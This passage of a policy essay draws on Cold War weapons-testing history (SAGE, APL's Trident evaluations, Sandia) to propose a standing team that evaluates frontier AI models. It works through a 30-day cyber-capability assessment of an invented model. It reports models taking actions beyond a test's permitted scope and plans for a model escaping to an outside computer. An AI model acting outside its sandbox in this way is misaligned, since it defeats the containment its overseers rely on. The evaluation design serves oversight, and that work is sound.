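The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957, almost a year before the first SAGE center began operating. SAGE could not stop such a missile. Its control centers also stood above ground, so missiles could have destroyed them before any bombers arrived. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by the time the Air Force finished the network in 1963, missiles had replaced aircraft as the main threat.

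Bombers were still a reasonable concern for several years after 1957, since the Soviet Union had only about four long-range missiles ready in 1961. Rozee goes further, arguing that SAGE never worked because Soviet bombers could easily have jammed its radars. That is too harsh, since the system tracked aircraft for two decades, but it never faced a real attack. Lincoln took jamming seriously enough to build an experimental radar in 1958 partly to study how to overcome it.

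### Whether a builder can advise against its own system

Lincoln Laboratory's engineers were good at finding and fixing faults in the SAGE air defense network. When its ground radars showed too much clutter, for example, they built a radar that worked at a longer wavelength. Telling the Air Force to stop buying SAGE would have been much harder, because the laboratory existed to develop air defenses and its staff had spent years on this one.

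A center would find it easier to give such advice if it had other work. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) explains that MIT did not want Lincoln to handle the detailed engineering of SAGE, so the Air Force sponsored MITRE to do it. Lincoln could then spend more time on missile warning and other new problems. It also ended its work on airborne radar in 1959, once manufacturers were ready to take over. MITRE's first big job was SAGE, so it had more to lose than Lincoln if the Air Force canceled the system.

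The Air Force sometimes checked its builders' test results itself. In 1954 Lincoln found that its new airborne radar worked better than the older type. The Air Force ran its own comparison in 1956, with both radars on the same kind of aircraft, and got the same result. This gave it independent evidence for buying the new radar.

A sponsor should do the same with AI. If MITRE helps an agency build a system of AI agents, MITRE's engineers should report every weakness they find, but another organization should advise the agency on whether to keep using the system.

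### How APL evaluates submarine missiles

APL has spent almost seventy years testing the Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missile system, which other organizations mostly build. In 1957, the Navy asked it to help assess the designs, tests and performance of Polaris, the first American ballistic missile for submarines. APL wrote a full test program in February 1959, more than a year before the first launch from a submerged submarine. It has since applied the same approach to six generations of missiles, according to *The Fleet Ballistic Missile Strategic Weapon System* (Gibson and Yanek, 2011).

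APL's analysts start with the decision the Navy needs to make, then choose what to measure, such as reliability, accuracy or how quickly a crew can launch. They work out which data they need and which instruments will collect them. After each test, they analyze the result, add it to the earlier ones and recommend corrections. If the existing tests cannot answer a question, they design another.

The evidence comes from several sources:

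- **Shakedown tests:** A new or overhauled submarine goes through checks and practice countdowns before it returns to service. Testers deliberately introduce faults during some of the countdowns, and the program ends with a missile launch.
- **Patrol data:** Submarines record how their equipment performs at sea. When Trident II arrived with a new sonar navigation system, APL designed an accuracy test that a crew could run during a normal patrol.
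- **Early test flights:** Crews launch missiles without nuclear warheads to establish how well a new type performs.
- **Later test flights:** Similar launches continue throughout the missile's life, to show whether age or modifications have changed its performance.

U.S. Navy Strategic Systems Programs, the office that runs the missile program, uses separate names for the three kinds of launch because each is used to learn something different. The results go to U.S. Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, and to the Joint Chiefs.

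A few flights cannot reveal a modest decline. Suppose a missile's reliability has fallen to 85% and the Navy launches 12 a year. The chance that all 12 succeed is:

0.85^12 = about 14%

The Navy could therefore have a perfect year and still have a problem. Over three years the chance of a perfect record falls to about 0.3%:

0.85^36 = about 0.003

This is why APL combines results over time. An early plan for Trident II called for 40 flights in the first three years, 260 more over the next 20, and another 56 during shakedowns. The Navy has flown far fewer. *FCET Success* (Daniels, 2016) reports that launches in March 2016 brought the number of successful flights to 160. With fewer flights, the patrol data and checks on individual parts matter more.

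Commanders can use the estimate directly. Suppose a plan requires a 95% chance that at least one missile works. If each missile is 95% reliable, one is enough. If reliability falls to 90%, the commander needs a second:

1 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 99%

A fall of five percentage points would double the number of missiles needed for that target. The commander doesn't need APL to recommend a policy, because a change in that percentage already changes the war plan.

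APL's estimates have limits. The Navy has tested the complete system with a live nuclear warhead only once, in 1962, so the estimates depend on combining separate tests of the missile and the warhead. The work can also be slow. Johns Hopkins APL's *Demonstration and Shakedown Operation* describes a 2023 launch from the USS Louisiana that was not fully evaluated until 2024.

### A standing team for AI models

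APL's approach suits AI models best, though a team using it would have to work much faster. A single study can be out of date before officials act on it. Kennedy's order came 44 months after Iklé's report, and AI developers would release many new models in that time. Analysts who join the government can act quickly, but they may lose their jobs after an election, and their knowledge of a model goes out of date unless someone keeps testing.

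A standing team would already have its staff, clearances, computers and agreements with developers when a new model arrived. It could run the same core tests on every version and spot a sudden jump in ability. It could also check whether an agency had installed a safeguard it promised. Nobody did this reliably for the Air Force's bombs before the Goldsboro accident.

The team could not combine results the way APL does, because 12 tests spread across four AI models may provide little evidence about the newest one, whereas 12 test flights of the same missile are all evidence about one design. The team could use old results to choose tests and notice changes, but it would need enough new tests to judge each model separately. It should also agree with officials in advance on what they will do if a result crosses a certain level, so that they can respond as directly as Strategic Command does.

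Studies like Iklé's would still be worth paying for when the solution can outlast a particular model. A reliable way for an agency to cut off an AI agent's access to its computers, for example, could remain useful through many generations of models. It would also help if some of the team's members spent a year in the office that receives its reports and learned what officials there can use.

### When the evaluators need the program

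A standing team comes to depend on the program it evaluates. APL would lose decades of work if the Navy gave up submarine missiles. Gibson and Yanek, who argue for testing throughout a weapon's life, worked at APL. The Navy asks APL how well the missiles perform, not whether the country should have them. A team with a long contract to test an agency's AI agents would have a similar reason to recommend another repair instead of ending their use.

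Even a team that speaks up may not get a response. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapons needed to be modified or retired for safety. Stevens recalled that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Sandia's staff showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to demonstrate what an accident could do. Some officials reacted angrily, including Don Cotter, who had helped sell the coded locks in the 1960s and by then held a senior Pentagon job. He and his colleagues took the briefing as an attack on their management of the weapons.

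In the 1980s senior officials also avoided questions about the safety of a nuclear missile carried by B-52s, though Sandia's engineers knew about the problem. It took outside pressure to get a decision. Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned crews from loading the missile onto alert bombers in peacetime.

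Secrecy can also keep bad test results from the people deciding a program's future. In June 2016 a Trident missile went off course after a British submarine launched it near Florida. The British government did not tell Parliament, which voted the next month to build new submarines for the missiles. The failure became public in January 2017.

A second tester can reduce the danger. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, reviewed the modified Trident II separately and found no loss of reliability. It also advised the Navy to use its regular test flights to learn more about how the missile performs across the full range of conditions it might be used in. An AI team's outside reviewers could likewise repeat some of its tests.

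The team should get its money from the official who relies on its results, not from the office that buys or runs the AI system. That official wants to know if the system fails, while the office may have a budget to defend. For a missile, the money would come from Strategic Command rather than the Navy's program office.

Individual testers also need a way to disagree. In a safety review of the Army's Pershing II missile, Stevens filed an official dissent. The Army's computerized exercises ran the countdown to one second before launch, and he feared that someone could turn an exercise into an unauthorized launch. John Wagner, an Army captain who had worked at Sandia, then found a solution, a device on the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal to allow a launch. An agency that relies on AI evaluators could give them the same right to dissent and require the official in charge to answer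 any dissent in writing before the system goes into use.

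## A worked example of one model assessed in 30 days

Suppose a developer plans to release Model X, an imaginary model, to trusted partners in 30 days and lets the government test it first. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon must tell the NSA's director whether the model's hacking ability makes it a covered frontier model. The threshold, the staffing and all of Model X's results are invented, but the prices and test designs are mostly based on real tests from 2026. Homeland Security's center would be further removed from the NSA, but this example uses the Software Engineering Institute because its staff size and budget are published.

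The Congressional Research Service has noted that the review period may be too short to find a model's risks. A recent government assessment took about that long. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. The published report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), includes a stock market figure from July 17, so the staff were apparently still editing it 31 days after the release. They had an easier job because anyone could download GLM-5.2 and they could run it on ordinary cloud servers.

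The order, as published in the Federal Register, offers the 30 days of access only for models already "covered". The example therefore assumes that the director has provisionally designated Model X based on the developer's own scores, and will confirm or withdraw the designation on day 30. The result would also help officials choose the trusted partners.

### The schedule

The order makes access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Negotiating these could take the whole 30 days, so the developer, the NSA and the center sign them beforehand. The center also needs cleared staff, secure computers and finished test networks before day 1.

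The example assumes a staff of 25. Ten run the main tests, five form a rival team, five look after the secure computers, three read the logs and two write the report. A reviewer with a security clearance, chosen by neither the NSA nor the center, oversees the work and can see the files at any time.

| Days | Work | What would stop it | How an overseer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree on the question and threshold | The NSA won't put the threshold in writing | No signed and dated threshold in the file |
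| 3–6 | Install the model and check the setup | The developer withholds a version without safeguards, or the center can't reproduce the developer's scores | Gaps in the access log, or scores that don't match |
| 7–16 | Test the model's abilities | The model reaches a computer outside the test | Network records that go directly to the overseer |
| 13–20 | Rival team's check | The rival team sees the main results early or gets too little computing | File access records and unspent computing money |
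| 21–23 | Developer's reply | The developer insists on a different conclusion | The developer's full comments |
| 24–28 | Classified report | An official asks the center to change the finding or drop a dissent | Differences between drafts, and interviews with dissenters |
| 29–30 | Briefing and public summary | The NSA holds back the summary | No summary on the center's website by day 30 |

### Days 1 to 6: the threshold and the setup

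The real threshold is classified. In the example, Model X meets the threshold if it can take over a hardened test network in at least half of its attempts, with no human help and at most $2,000 of computing per attempt. Both numbers are assumptions.

The spending limit is necessary because a model usually does better when it can work longer. Testers measure this work in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Each time AISI doubled the number of tokens, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. Without a limit, testers could move a model across the threshold just by spending more or less.

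The developer then installs two versions of Model X. One has no safeguards, to show what the model can do, and the other is the version the developer plans to release. The center records a digital fingerprint of each version's files. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered the files.

Next, the center repeats some of the developer's tests. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 to rule out errors in its setup. Small details can matter, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. If the center's scores for Model X are too low, it has to find out why before going on, because a badly installed model can look safer than it is.

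### Days 7 to 20: the tests and the rival team

The main team takes its test design from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Model X tries 96 short tasks five times each, then makes ten attempts on each of three simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The short tasks test individual skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, while the networks test whether the model can combine those skills into a complete attack.

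Running the attempts takes little of this time. According to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a run of that length with Claude Opus 4.6 took about ten hours. At that speed, a center running ten attempts at once would finish all 30 in about 30 hours. Most of the schedule is for repairing failed runs and reading the logs.

The log readers check whether the model stayed within the test. AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, most of them from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. The example has 40 network runs, including the rival team's. At the same rate, the center would expect a problem in about three of them:

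40 × (10 ÷ 122) = 3.3

If Model X reaches an outside computer, the center stops every run, warns the computer's owner and the developer, and closes the gap that let it out. If that takes more than a few days, the center reports that the tests are incomplete instead of rushing the remaining ones.

The rival team cannot see the main team's results. It builds its own software tools and gives the model 400 million tokens per attempt, which stays within the $2,000 limit. In the invented results, Model X takes over the hardest network in 4 of 10 attempts for the main team and 8 of 10 for the rival team. If the center had run only the standard tests, it would have reported that the model probably fell short.

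Real evaluators also reach different results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI reported in December that the same model had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The targets differed, so both results may be right, but an official who saw only one could get the wrong impression.

### Days 21 to 30: the reply and the report

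The developer gets three days to correct facts and identify trade secrets. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows a useful way to handle disagreements. It quotes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then adds that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. In the example, Model X's developer objects that no security staff were defending the test networks. The objection is correct, so the center includes it in the finding.

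The classified report goes to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on the same day. The public summary gives the model's name, the test dates, the general conclusion and the level of confidence, but leaves out the attack methods and the threshold.

Officials may not wait 30 days. In 2026 the administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch 12 days after its limited release, according to the Center for American Progress. If the research center has only 12 days, it should drop the short tasks and keep the setup check and the rival team.

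### What it would cost

The example prices staff at about $186,000 per person per year, the Software Engineering Institute's average based on the Federation of American Scientists' figures. It prices the network runs from AISI's figure of roughly $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, and the short tasks from AISI's average of about $10 per attempt in another set of tests. It multiplies both AISI figures by five because Bowley reports that Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6.

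| Item | Calculation | Cost | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for one month | 25 × $186,000 ÷ 12 | $387,500 | Number of people |
| Short tasks | 96 × 5 × $50 | $24,000 | Price of Model X |
| Main network runs | 3 × 10 × $425 | $12,750 | Price and number of networks |
| Rival team's runs | 10 × $1,700 | $17,000 | Price and number of runs |
| Repeats, safeguard tests and monitoring | Same as all computing above | $53,750 | Whole amount |
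| **Total** | | **$495,000** | |

Twelve models a year would take 25 staff-years, or about $4.6 million, plus $1.3 million for computing:

$4.6 million + $1.3 million = $5.9 million

The staff cost is about 0.16% of the $2,886.3 million that Congress allowed for technical staff at the defense centers in fiscal year 2026. The total cost is 4.5% of the Software Engineering Institute's budget and 3.8% of what RAND's three defense centers spent in 2024. It is more than half of the $10 million limit Congress set on NIST's spending to expand its AI work through CAISSI.

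The real cost would probably be higher. Staff who assess a model every month have no time to build new test networks, and AISI spent five months on its hardest one. If eight people spent five months on each of three new networks a year, they would add ten staff-years:

8 × 5 × 3 ÷ 12 = 10 staff-years, or about $1.9 million

Two developers could also submit models in the same month, which would require a second team. If the center paid twice as much per person to compete with AI companies, the original $5.9 million would rise to about $10.5 million. These figures exclude the secure computers needed to run a frontier model on a classified system, and those computers could cost more than everything else.

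### If the model changes after the test

Developers often keep training a model after testers receive a copy. In 2026 AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The earlier version took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anthropic gave the newer version to its partners, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

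With so few attempts, two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also took over a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed. An official relying on the earlier test could have badly underestimated the version that partners received.

The center's finding should therefore apply only to the version it tested. Before release, the center compares the digital fingerprints. If they differ, the rival team repeats its ten runs, which would cost $17,000 and take about two days at the speed Bowley describes. The fingerprint would not reveal new software tools that make the same model more capable, so the developer must report those too.

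### If the NSA sets the threshold and applies it

The NSA helps work out the threshold, and the order gives "such a determination" to the agency's director. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, designating a model, or both. Under any of these readings, the NSA takes part in both steps, and the Federation of American Scientists objects to that overlap.

Suppose the NSA sees that Model X succeeded 8 times in 10 and raises the threshold from 50% to 90%. Model X would no longer be covered, although every number in the center's report would still be correct. The NSA might do this if the Defense Department wanted to start using the model quickly. The NSA might instead lower the threshold if it wanted early access to more models for its own intelligence work.

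A threshold can also be wrong from the start. For example, a model that fails against hardened networks might still break into hundreds of small hospitals with weak security. The center cannot make the NSA choose a sensible threshold, but it can reduce these problems by giving the overseer a sealed copy of the threshold before testing and by reporting the number of successes as well as the yes-or-no answer.

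### The finding an official would receive

Eight successes in ten attempts is good evidence, but not conclusive. A model that succeeded exactly half the time would do at least that well in about one set of ten in 18:

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 5.5%

The result also depends on a single network. CAISI reported a wider range of uncertainty for the cyber ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, because it had used only one set of 41 tasks. The center therefore tells the director that its confidence is moderate. The imaginary page reads:

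- **Claim:** Model X probably meets the threshold for a covered frontier model. Without human help, it took over our hardest network in 8 of 10 attempts, at about $1,700 each. We did not test its knowledge of biological weapons or whether it would attack without being told to.
- **Confidence:** Moderate. The rival team's result is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from ten attempts on one network.
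- **Main assumption:** Attackers could get the model without its safeguards and build tools as good as the rival team's. The developer notes that no security staff were defending the network.
- **Dissent:** Two members of the main team think the model falls short. It succeeded in only 4 of 10 standard attempts, and they doubt that most attackers could build the rival team's tools.
- **What would change the answer:** We would withdraw the claim if the model succeeded in fewer than half of 20 further attempts on a second hardened network under the same spending limit. If the developer changes the model before release, this finding no longer applies until we repeat the test.
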